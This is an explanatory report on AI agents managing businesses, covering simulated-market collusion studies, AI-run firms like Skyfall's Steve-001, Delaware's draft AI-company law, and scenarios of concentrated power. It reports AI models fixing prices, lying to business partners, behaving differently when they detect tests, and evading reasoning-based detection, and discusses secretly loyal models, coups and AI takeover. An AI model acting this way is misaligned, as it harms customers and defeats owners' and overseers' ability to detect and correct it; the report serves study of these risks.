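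The harder problem is that the models often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Andon Labs thinks a model that believes its actions affect no real people can more easily rationalise price fixing. Such a model might behave better with real paying customers.

A model might also behave worse in real use than in a test. If it recognises the test, it may avoid collusion because it expects the testers to disapprove, which could also explain Opus 5.5's thirty refusals. Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily an act could be detected rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

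### Why the law looks for an agreement

American law treats the vending agents' emails very differently from the silent coordination of the DeepSeek agents. The Sherman Act's rule against cartels covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that the companies agreed, not only that they charged high prices.

Petrol stations are the usual example of tacit collusion. One owner sees the station across the road raise its price and does the same. Customers pay more, just as they would if the two owners had met in secret. To forbid this, a judge would have to order the owner to ignore a publicly displayed price, or decide what the price should be. Courts have been reluctant to do either, and they have been able to tolerate tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain.

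*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents remove this justification. If agents can coordinate reliably without communicating, customers suffer the same harm as from an illegal cartel, but prosecutors have no agreement to point to. The company can even show that it told its agent not to collude.

If two companies' chatbots agreed by email to raise prices, the emails would be ordinary evidence of a conspiracy. But if the law punishes only agents that write to each other, companies have a perverse incentive to use agents that can keep prices high without communicating.

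The authorities have started to adapt. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, over the sharing of competitors' data. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%, which supports the theory behind that case. California has passed a law that helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

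### Testing agents before they set prices

The certification proposal would go much further. It would presume that reasoning agents collude, and a company would have to show otherwise in simulations before letting one make decisions that affect a market. The proposal's supporters concede that simulated markets leave out uncertain demand and reputational risk, among other things. They reply that real markets also have conditions that make collusion easier, such as stable sets of competitors and predictable seasons. Because nobody knows the exact demand for a real product, researchers can rarely tell from real prices alone how much of a markup comes from collusion.

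They also reject the argument that AI agents should be as free as human managers to respond to a rival's price. In their view, the law never approved of tacit collusion and tolerated it only because it was rare and hard to prove. That is a fair point about the law's purpose, but it doesn't show that AI agents will often collude outside the laboratory. The results with five sellers suggest that such collusion may be confined to markets with few competitors.

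A certificate for a single agent would also be hard to interpret, because collusion depends on who else is in the market. The same kind of patient agent raised prices by 22% alongside a copy of itself, but by 2% against a Q-learning program that had stopped learning. Testers would have to try each agent against its likely rivals and repeat the tests when those rivals changed models. The changes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show how soon a result could go out of date.

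### Whether written reasoning gives collusion away

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, which should make secret deals easier to discover. In the vending games, it often did. After one price agreement, Opus 4.8 wrote that "the collusion held perfectly", which a human executive would probably not have put in writing.

Innocent-looking reasoning is poor evidence that an AI agent isn't colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that agents could behave very collusively or very competitively without another language model being able to detect a difference in their written reasoning. An investigator who read only the reasoning would catch only the agents that described their collusion.

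Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that trade shares. They rank evidence roughly as an auditor would, with an agent's explanation of its own conduct lowest, records of its orders and messages higher, and records held by outsiders, such as an exchange or a broker, highest. A reviewer can also rerun a decision with one input changed. If an agent lowers its price when it can no longer see its competitor's, that is evidence of how it set its original price, whatever the agent wrote at the time.

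If AI managers negotiated a merger, their stored messages and offers would be a better record than two executives' memories of a dinner, but the reasons they stored might not be any more reliable.

### From prices to whole companies

The agents in these experiments bargained over prices, products and supplies. None of the experiments had two AI-run firms negotiate a merger, so they offer only indirect evidence about how such talks would go. Several models proposed illegal agreements or lied to a business partner because it would improve their score, which suggests that a manager without a salary or a career can still have a reason for secrecy.

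An experiment could also test whether an agent would betray its own owner in a merger. Researchers could instruct the target's agent to get the best price, then let the buyer's agent offer to keep it running in the combined company if it accepted a price of 106 instead of holding out for 120. An agent that took the offer would be accepting the equivalent of a side payment, like a human chief executive who agrees to a lower price to keep their job.

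## AI-run businesses now operating, and the law proposed for them

AI agents run a few small businesses with real customers and money, though people still choose which businesses to buy. Officials in Delaware have drafted a law that would let an AI agent be a company's legally recognised manager.

### Skyfall's three acquisitions

Skyfall AI is the San Francisco start-up behind the amusement-park game in which human players far outscored language models. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small company and put an AI in charge. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall offered up to $1 million for a business selling software subscriptions or goods online. Skyfall aimed to double the business's revenue in six months, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*.

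By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and handed them to a network of AI agents called Steve-001. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Steve-001 had run the first two for a little over two months and the third for a week.

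All these figures come from Skyfall, which keeps the businesses anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check them. They also measure revenue, not profit. If Steve spent an extra $15,000 a month on advertising to raise sales from $10,000 to $22,770, revenue would rise by 127.7% but the owner would be worse off. The second business's results are even harder to interpret. Skyfall says the business's revenue "stabilized" after five years of decline, but if revenue had been falling by 2% a month, two more months of that trend would have left it only 4% lower, close to the actual result. The first business might also have grown under any attentive new owner.

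Skyfall advertised for owners who wanted to sell, bought their companies and then put Steve in charge. Its announcements do not describe Steve looking for companies to buy or valuing them. The results therefore don't show whether an AI manager told to double revenue would try to do so by buying other companies.

The human owner also sets Steve's goals and permissions. Before Steve acts, a program called a policy engine checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requires the owner's approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally. The policy engine applies both rules the owner wrote and rules the system learned over time. An owner would need to know whether a learned rule could loosen a limit, especially since Steve can rewrite its own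 code.

Steve has already had a coordination problem familiar from human companies. During a website update, an agent responsible for growth gave a task to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes, a change that might have taken a human company several meetings.

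### More buyers for small companies

Skyfall has set aside another $2 million to buy five start-ups, an average of $400,000 each. It has at least one competitor, Rocketable, whose founder wants to run software products with teams of AI agents instead of employees. In a profile published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he asks to meet owners of products that earn $250,000 to $600,000 a year.

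PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* explains that AI managers could lead to more acquisitions of this kind because small companies are expensive to manage for what they earn. Suppose a business makes $200,000 a year before paying its manager $120,000. Its profit is $80,000, and a buyer who pays four times annual profit would offer $320,000. If an AI system could manage the business for $20,000, the profit would be $180,000 and the same buyer could offer $720,000.

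The seller could install the same AI system and keep the higher profit, so the effect depends on buyers having better systems than sellers or using them more skillfully. If they do, AI management would increase the number of mergers even though the AI had no wish to expand. Merger review would miss nearly all of them. A company could buy 300 businesses at $400,000 each for a total of $120 million, which is less than the filing threshold for a single deal.

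### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Andon Labs, which runs the simulated vending contests, also has real businesses. In about mid-2025, it installed an AI-operated vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that within six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and an office vending machine serves a small, steady group of customers.

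Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Quinn reports that Luna decides what to stock, sets prices, hires employees and writes a monthly blog post about the store. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm. Petersson describes AI agents that hire staff and manage supply chains, which suggests that they can already do much of a small-business manager's work, including supervising people.

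In December 2026 Andon Labs gave agents $15,000 and three days to build real businesses. A test this short can show whether an agent finds customers quickly, but not whether it would invest well, because a three-day limit rewards quick sales over anything that pays off later. By comparison, the first waiting period alone in an American merger review usually lasts 30 days.

### AI in the boardrooms of large companies

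Large companies have given AI much less authority. Birchall quotes Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, as saying that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. Some boards have reportedly used it to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and others rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues.

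Brian Stafford, who heads the boardroom software company Diligent, expects boards to rely less on outside advisers as AI fills gaps in directors' knowledge. In a merger, a board with its own AI analysis of the target might depend less on a banker who earns a fee only if the deal closes. However, the AI would work from the same projections as the banker unless someone gave it better ones.

Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors and senior executives, and 49% of the directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions humans should keep. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, thinks giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, worries that boards will defer to a system they don't understand. He knows of boards that have given a bot a vote, but calls this "very uncommon".

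Companies have also announced AI executives mainly for effect. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed an AI system called VITAL to its board (Romanova, 2025, *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*). The Polish drinks company Dictador later named a humanoid robot, Mika, as its chief executive, but according to PYMNTS, people still made the major decisions.

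### From small businesses to large mergers

Skyfall and Andon Labs have shown that AI agents can run a small business for months. But their businesses are poor tests of the agency problem, because each has a single owner who can read every message and change the rules at any time. The scattered shareholders of a listed company have much less control. The AI managers also face no board, rival bidder or competition authority. An AI manager that behaved well under close supervision might behave differently in a company too complex for its owners to follow.

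Small businesses also give an AI manager much more to learn from than large mergers do. Steve tried different customer emails, compared the results and kept the best versions. A company can send thousands of emails in a month, but it may make one large merger in five years and wait another five to learn whether it worked. It would take nearly 200 mergers to reliably distinguish a manager whose deals succeed 60% of the time from one whose deals succeed half the time. No company makes that many large mergers, so people could trust an AI manager with them because it did well with emails and prices, without enough evidence that it is good at mergers.

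Skyfall could get more relevant evidence from its next five purchases by having Steve rank the start-ups that apply and forecast their profits before anyone at the company chooses among them. Skyfall could later compare its own judgment with Steve's. Five deals would be too few to settle much, but a few dozen firms doing the same could build a useful record.

### Delaware's draft

In 2025 Delaware's legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies are exempt from some rules. State senator Stephanie Hansen said in a State of Delaware announcement that the sandbox would test AI agents in corporate governance and put Delaware "ahead of other states". The resulting bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

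Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member in the draft. Under the general rules, the member could be a person or a Delaware company, but only organisations could apply to the sandbox, so a person would first have to set up an ordinary company. Applicants would have to describe the risks, list the state laws they wanted waived, prove they had enough capital, and swear they could shut down the AI agent.

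The AI manager would run the company without routine human supervision. It could sign contracts and decide when to pay profits to the owner. The company could have any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to state that purpose publicly and stay within it. The AI manager would also have to record every action, and the owner could read all of these records, which is far more information than shareholders get in an ordinary merger.

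A draft may exclude AI-run shops, though it seems to invite them. It lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity leaves out individuals. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell software to a restaurant but not a sandwich to a passer-by, so a shop like Andon Market could not take part.

The owner would always need to have a human "member representative" to act for it and receive legal papers. The draft places duties of loyalty and care on the owner, but does not make the representative answerable for the AI's decisions. If the AI manager stopped working, the owner would have to appoint a new one within 30 days and run the company in the meantime.

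### Who pays for the AI's mistakes

The company would owe its debts, and the owner would generally not have to pay them. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that any limited liability company works this way. The owner would be protected from liability for what the AI did only if the AIC had adequate capital at the time, including a minimum set by Delaware's secretary of state. The protection would not cover owners who used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who let it do business they should have known was outside its stated purpose.

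Suppose the minimum is $1 million, and an AIC with $1.2 million causes $10 million of harm. If the protection holds, the victims can collect at most $1.2 million and lose the other $8.8 million. But the draft also requires the owner to keep adding money to keep the company adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. With $10 million in new liabilities, the company would need more than $11 million in assets, so its creditors could demand about $9.8 million from the owner. Another clause says an owner is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and if it chose the duty to add money, the owner would have almost no protection.

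Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A difference between AICs and ordinary companies supports his view. If a human manager defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the manager as well as the company, and a prosecutor may be able to send the manager to prison. An AI manager has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. An owner with less at stake personally might let an AIC take risks that a human manager would refuse.

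Supporters answer that AI agents are already doing business and that victims need someone to sue. In a Fortune (2026) commentary, they argue that a company form makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives damages "a defined target". The draft does help victims in one respect, by making it easier to prove what an agent knew or intended. Many legal claims depend on such proof, which is hard to establish for software. The draft would presume that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its actions. A company whose agent lied to a supplier would therefore find it hard to argue that the agent had not intended to deceive.

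### State supervision

A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the secretary of state, would approve or reject each application, normally within 30 days. The governor would appoint four members and the secretary two more, and each could dismiss their own appointees at any time. If the two officials agreed, they could probably count on seven of the ten votes, one more than needed.

The committee could exempt an applicant from state rules, but the agency in charge of a rule could veto its waiver. The committee could not waive criminal or consumer protection law, and a state cannot waive federal merger review. Each test could last up to two years. The secretary of state could halt a test immediately and order the company dissolved, on grounds as broad as harm to the state's interests. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court.

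These powers would make an AIC much easier to stop than an ordinary corporation. The law would also expire three years after enactment unless legislators extended it. But the state has a financial reason to let the number of AICs grow. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and the secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the AI commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to state revenues. She wants to make the new form permanent if the test goes well. The annual tax would be $1,000, so even 10,000 AICs would bring in only $10 million a year, about half a percent of what Delaware now collects from companies.

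### Whether an AIC could merge or buy others

The draft has no procedure for merging an AIC with another company. An owner could sell an AIC only as a whole, to a single buyer who qualified as an owner, and would have to file the change with the state. The AI manager could not sell the company without the owner's consent. If the owner were a large corporation, its human executives, with their own ambitions, would decide on the sale.

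An AIC also may not own another AIC, but the Delaware General Assembly draft does not stop it from buying an ordinary company. The draft lets an AIC do anything "necessary or convenient" for its business, so an AIC whose stated purpose was to acquire software companies could apparently do what Skyfall does, with an AI choosing the targets. An AIC could also own an ordinary Delaware company that owned a second AIC. The text does not rule out such an arrangement, though the committee could refuse to approve it.

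One corporation could own many AICs, each with a separate application. The public register would list them as separate companies, even if their AI managers were all copies of one model.

### Companies with no human owner

Some legal scholars think that AI could control a company without any new law. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, described how a person could form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds the company to follow an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed that such companies were possible and warned that they would suit criminals, because there would be nobody to punish. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay, the founder of the software company Norm Ai, and a co-author argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company (Nay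 and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer dispute Bayern's reading of the law. Statutes commonly dissolve a company after a set period without members, and a court might refuse to let a private agreement override that rule. Even if Bayern's method is valid, the company would need a bank, suppliers and customers willing to deal with it. An AI agent may not need the method, since a human owner who signs whatever the agent proposes gives it nearly the same control.

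Delaware's draft would require an AIC without a member to dissolve, but it may still allow an AIC that no person owns. If an AIC bought an ordinary Delaware company and the AIC's owner then transferred the AIC to that company, each would own the other and no person would own either. The draft does not expressly forbid this. The state would still have the name of a human representative and the power to dissolve the AIC, but no human owner could dismiss the AI manager.

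### Confidential records and the inquiry in Congress

The draft would keep most of what the state learned from these tests out of public view. Applications, progress reports and other records that companies gave the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The state could share them with other authorities, but committee members would have to keep them confidential. The public would see each company's name, owner and stated purpose, and a final report within six months of the last test.

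Companies have a fair reason to want some of this secrecy, since public applications would reveal unfinished products to competitors. But the exemption covers much more than trade secrets. It could apply to a report that an AI manager had deceived a supplier, which other states would need to know about before copying the law. A narrower rule could keep code and customer data confidential but make failures public.

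Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the programme co-wrote the *Fortune* article promoting the plan with the founder of a company that stands to benefit. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry's role in the proposal. TechSpot reports that Comer fears owners could escape liability, and that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

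As of late November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature. State representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on it, expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because it would impose a new tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

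## How a few AI-run firms could gain lasting power

The businesses that AI agents manage today, such as Skyfall's three acquisitions and Andon Labs' shop, are too small to threaten anyone. The fear is about AI agents running companies the size of Google or Walmart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it has to explain how a company's influence would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

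### How concentrated companies are now

American business was becoming more concentrated long before AI. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) measured the trend using tax statistics for 1918 to 2018. The statistics group companies into size bands, so they had to estimate the largest companies' shares. Between the early 1930s and 2018, the top 1% of corporations went from holding 70% of all corporate assets to 97%, and the top 0.1% went from 47% to 88%.

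Most of the increase came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and later in services, retail and wholesale, so recent events such as the spread of the internet can't explain the whole trend. In a summary of the study, Kwon and colleagues suggest that technology may have made large organisations easier to manage. They leave open whether generative AI will continue the trend or help small firms coordinate without a large firm.

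These figures do not show a handful of companies taking over. The top 0.1% now consists of several thousand firms, and studies of only the 20 or so largest tend to find weaker trends. Even the largest company earns less than 1% of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Some parts of the AI industry are more concentrated than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each stage of the industry's supply chain. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

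| Stage of the supply chain | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 1 |

The markets for AI models and cloud computing score below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the American merger guidelines, but the stages that supply them score far above it. Three firms make almost all of the memory, and one firm does nearly 90% of the chip packaging.

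The low scores for models and cloud computing may understate how few companies matter. Akimitsu's index treats every provider as independent, but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, noted in 2025 that Microsoft backs OpenAI and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Google therefore competes with a company it has invested in. Scoring each stage separately also misses companies that hold a moderate share of several stages. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a small group of companies that combine computing infrastructure, cloud services, data, models and distribution channels.

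### Market share, profit and political power

A company can dominate its market and still have little political power. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the leading-edge lithography machines, so that market has the highest possible score on the HHI, a measure of market concentration. But governments use export controls to decide which countries may buy the machines.

High concentration does not always bring high profits. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales over the century in which concentration rose. Prices did rise relative to the cost of producing one more unit. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years. Both findings can be true because a software company can charge far more than an extra copy costs and still spend most of the money on research.

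In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous expert pointed out that ten companies, most of them in AI, now make up a large part of the S&P 500's value. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and they can collapse if those profits don't come.

Companies can also seek political influence without having a monopoly. Gautam Mukunda writes in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. They backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda argues that the spending may still have warned politicians elsewhere. That is possible, but we can't tell from the election result how many of them were frightened.

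### Replacing the people who could refuse

A leader who wants to do something illegal or outrageous normally needs help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. If a plan needs 50 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With only three people, the chance rises to about 86%.

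Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They call an AI system singularly loyal if it openly obeys one person or a small group. A head of state could put such systems in the army and the civil service, and a chief executive could use them to replace employees. In one of their scenarios, an AI company trains a system to do its senior engineers' work and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out lawful orders that a person might have refused.

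Such a workforce could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

human-level workers around the clock.

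Very few people might control these firms. A company could have good safety reasons to keep its most dangerous systems from the public and from most of its own staff. Its chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, for example by arguing that monitoring slowed the work. Once AI systems did the research, hardly any human researchers would need access.

The strongest reply is that companies still depend on people. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Luna still hires people to work in Andon Labs' shop, and a large AI company relies on chip makers, power stations and banks staffed by people outside the company. These examples are direct evidence about the present, but the reply will weaken as AI takes over more jobs.

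AI workers might also refuse an order, but copies of one model will usually all obey it or all reject it, so 50 copies don't provide 50 independent chances of refusal. A model that reliably refused to break the law would therefore be a stronger check than 50 people. But the person giving the orders may also control the model's training, and a model's stated principles can be weak, as Fable 5 showed when it wavered over price fixing.

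### Secret loyalties

People can at least see whom an openly loyal AI workforce serves. A secretly loyal system would appear to work for its user while advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model respond in a fixed way to a particular trigger. A secretly loyal system would look for ways to help whoever it really served in situations nobody had planned for.

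Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI models. A chief executive with an obedient AI research staff could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on. Governments and armies might eventually adopt a model from this line while the executive was still the only human who knew about the loyalty. In a fictional scenario by Davidson and colleagues, an official named Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project. His systems pass every security test, and the military deploys them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

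A developer whose model managed hundreds of companies could gain influence over them without owning a share in any. Each AI manager could favour the developer's products or advise its company's board to accept a low takeover bid from the developer.

Nobody has yet built a system with loyalties this flexible, and auditors might catch one if somebody did. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a much simpler loyalty to a politician in small models. Questioning the models mostly failed to reveal it, but checking the training data turned up planted examples. An outside auditor therefore needs access to the training data, which a company could refuse by citing security or trade secrets. Davidson and colleagues add that an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the company's may miss what the company has hidden.

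### Buying influence over the rules

A company can also change the rules openly. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the money and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Delaware offers a modest example of how financial dependence can influence lawmakers. In 2025, its legislators passed a law on conflicted deals partly because they feared losing more companies after Tesla left.

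Rules might do little to constrain a company that grew large enough. Davidson and colleagues briefly describe how a company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI could legally buy most of a country's resources and become its government in practice.

How long a company's fast growth lasts matters more here than how fast it is. A company with 1% of world output, more than any has today, would produce half of world output after about 20 years if it grew by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%. If competitors caught up after five years and the company then grew no faster than everyone else, its share would stay at about 3%.

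States could step in long before the 20 years were up. They control armies and courts, and no AI company does. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how people, states, companies and AI systems can check each other's power. A state can ban an AI system or nationalise a company, for example, and a company can lobby the state. Courts have also ruled against the largest companies. In 2024 an American judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search.

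These powers exist in law, so the reply does not depend on analogy. But it holds only if officials are willing to use them. A government that relied on one company for tax revenue, software and weapons might find that breaking it up would do too much damage.

### How long a lead could last

The falling cost of entry is the best reason to doubt that one company could stay ahead for decades. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models was rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 3. Suppose the most advanced model costs $1 billion to train today. If these trends continue and computing prices stay the same, matching that model in two years would cost about $111 million, while training the most advanced model of that time would cost about $6.25 billion. Many more companies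 could then afford to build a model as good as today's best, though fewer could afford to compete for the lead.

The record partly supports this. A dataset of the costliest models, cited by Davidson and colleagues, includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now trail the leading closed models by some months. Companies that use AI managers could therefore switch to a slightly weaker model if the leading developer abused its position.

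A lead of a few months might become a much bigger gap in capability if AI took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software would then advance as much in the first four months as in three years at earlier rates. In that case, a rival four months behind would be as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT. This is a forecast, whereas the falling costs and growing number of developers have been measured. But those measurements come from years when people did most of the research, so they may be a poor guide to a period when AI does it.

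Firms with similar technology can still differ greatly in power. A follower with a nearly identical model but a hundredth of the leader's computing power could run only a hundredth as many AI workers. Open weights make a model easier to copy, but the follower would still need enough chips to run it.

### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also influence institutions through voting and consumer choice. As AI replaces human labour and judgment, institutions need people less, and these forms of influence weaken too.

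People could lose power to AI-run firms through steps that each look sensible, without anyone intending that result. A company might give management to AI because a competitor has done so and cut its costs. Its directors might keep their right to overrule the AI but use it less as the AI's decisions become harder to follow. The government might tax the profits and pay people who have lost their jobs.

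The change in where tax revenue comes from could have the largest political effect. In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages provide 80% of government revenue, so a general strike is a serious threat. After automation, wages provide 5% and a few AI-run companies provide 80%. The government now loses little revenue in a strike, but it can't afford to lose one of the companies. Elections continue, but politicians have a strong financial reason to listen to the companies instead of voters.

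Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other. As companies grow richer, they can shape political decisions and what people read and watch. These political and cultural changes can then help the companies grow.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking will organise, strike, vote and perhaps riot, so a society is unlikely to become powerless without resisting. Jedlička expects major conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to the prospect of it.

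Opposition has already appeared. The winner of the New York primary had supported an AI safety bill, and a congressional committee is investigating Delaware's plan for AI-managed companies. These examples support Jedlička's claim that people will resist. But his argument that resistance can redirect the technology rests mostly on social theory and historical cases he offers as illustrations. In most of those cases, employers and governments still needed the protesters.

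### Who would end up in control

If AI were openly loyal to a human owner or ruler, that person would be in control. A founder with enough votes to decide what a company does could use an obedient AI workforce to carry out plans that human employees would have resisted.

If an AI model were secretly loyal to the people who developed it, they could gain control of the companies it managed. The owners of those companies would still receive dividends and elect directors, and might never learn that they had lost control.

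Gradual disempowerment could leave no human in control. Shareholders would still legally own the companies, but they would approve whatever the AI managers proposed. If competition rewarded growth, the companies might keep expanding even though no owner had asked for it.

A coup led by a person could also turn into an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems might only pretend to be loyal to the person staging the coup, then take power for themselves after it succeeds.

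These differences matter because protection against one outcome can make another more likely. If owners could always rewrite an AI manager's objective, humans would be less likely to lose control altogether, but a would-be dictator could use the same power to make the AI obey.

### What could make such power permanent

Human leaders eventually die or retire, and companies are more likely to be sold as their chief executives near retirement. 80,000 Hours argues that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely.

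However, developers replace AI models much faster than boards replace executives, and new versions can behave differently, as the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 showed. An AI regime would last only if its goals passed from each model to the next, so its survival would depend more on who controls the training of new models than on software not aging.

A hidden goal might not survive many generations. If auditors had an independent 20% chance of finding it in each new model, it would have only an 11% chance of going undetected through ten. But the chances would not be independent, because auditors who missed the goal once might miss it again for the same reason, and they might be using AI tools from the same developer.

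People could also deliberately make a company's objective hard to change. A founder could write it into the charter and leave the controlling shares to a trust that had to defend it. The mutual ownership that Delaware's draft may allow would go further, leaving no person with the right to appoint a new manager. Courts and legislatures can override such arrangements, but a company that also influenced the legislature would be much harder to correct.

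Dependence could stop customers and governments from acting against an AI-run firm even when they had the right to. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns of rising switching costs. Akimitsu shows why a supplier can be powerful without charging much. If a part makes up 5% of a product's cost, doubling the part's price raises the product's cost by 5%, but withholding the part stops the customer from making the product. An AI manager might likewise cost little to rent, but a company that had dismissed its human managers could not operate without it.

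AI companies have the same weakness, because they need packaging, memory and lithography machines from a few suppliers, many of them abroad. A foreign government could cut off new chips to a company it considered dangerous, though the company could keep using the chips it already had.

Davidson and colleagues note that other countries could also prevent a regime that controlled only one state from making its power permanent. Their most extreme scenario therefore requires one country to gain a decisive lead over all the others.

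*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that market dominance is rarely permanent, because new technologies and business models have displaced many firms that once seemed unassailable. This is an argument from analogy, since none of those firms had an AI workforce. Concentration can also rise even if no single firm stays dominant. Kwon and colleagues' data do not track individual companies, so the largest ones may have been replacing each other for a century while their combined share grew. Such turnover would make it hard for any one company to keep its power, but it would not return influence to small firms.

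The British East India Company is a closer comparison because it governed. According to Mukunda, its army of about 260,000 was twice the size of Britain's, and in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or received pay from it. It won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. Britain nationalised it only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, more than ninety years later.

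The company's fall shows that a state can take power back from a corporation, although the British state kept that power and did not return it to Indians. The rebellion began among the company's own Indian soldiers. An AI-run company with automated security would have no soldiers who could mutiny, which makes this precedent less reassuring.

### Remedies and the steps they would block

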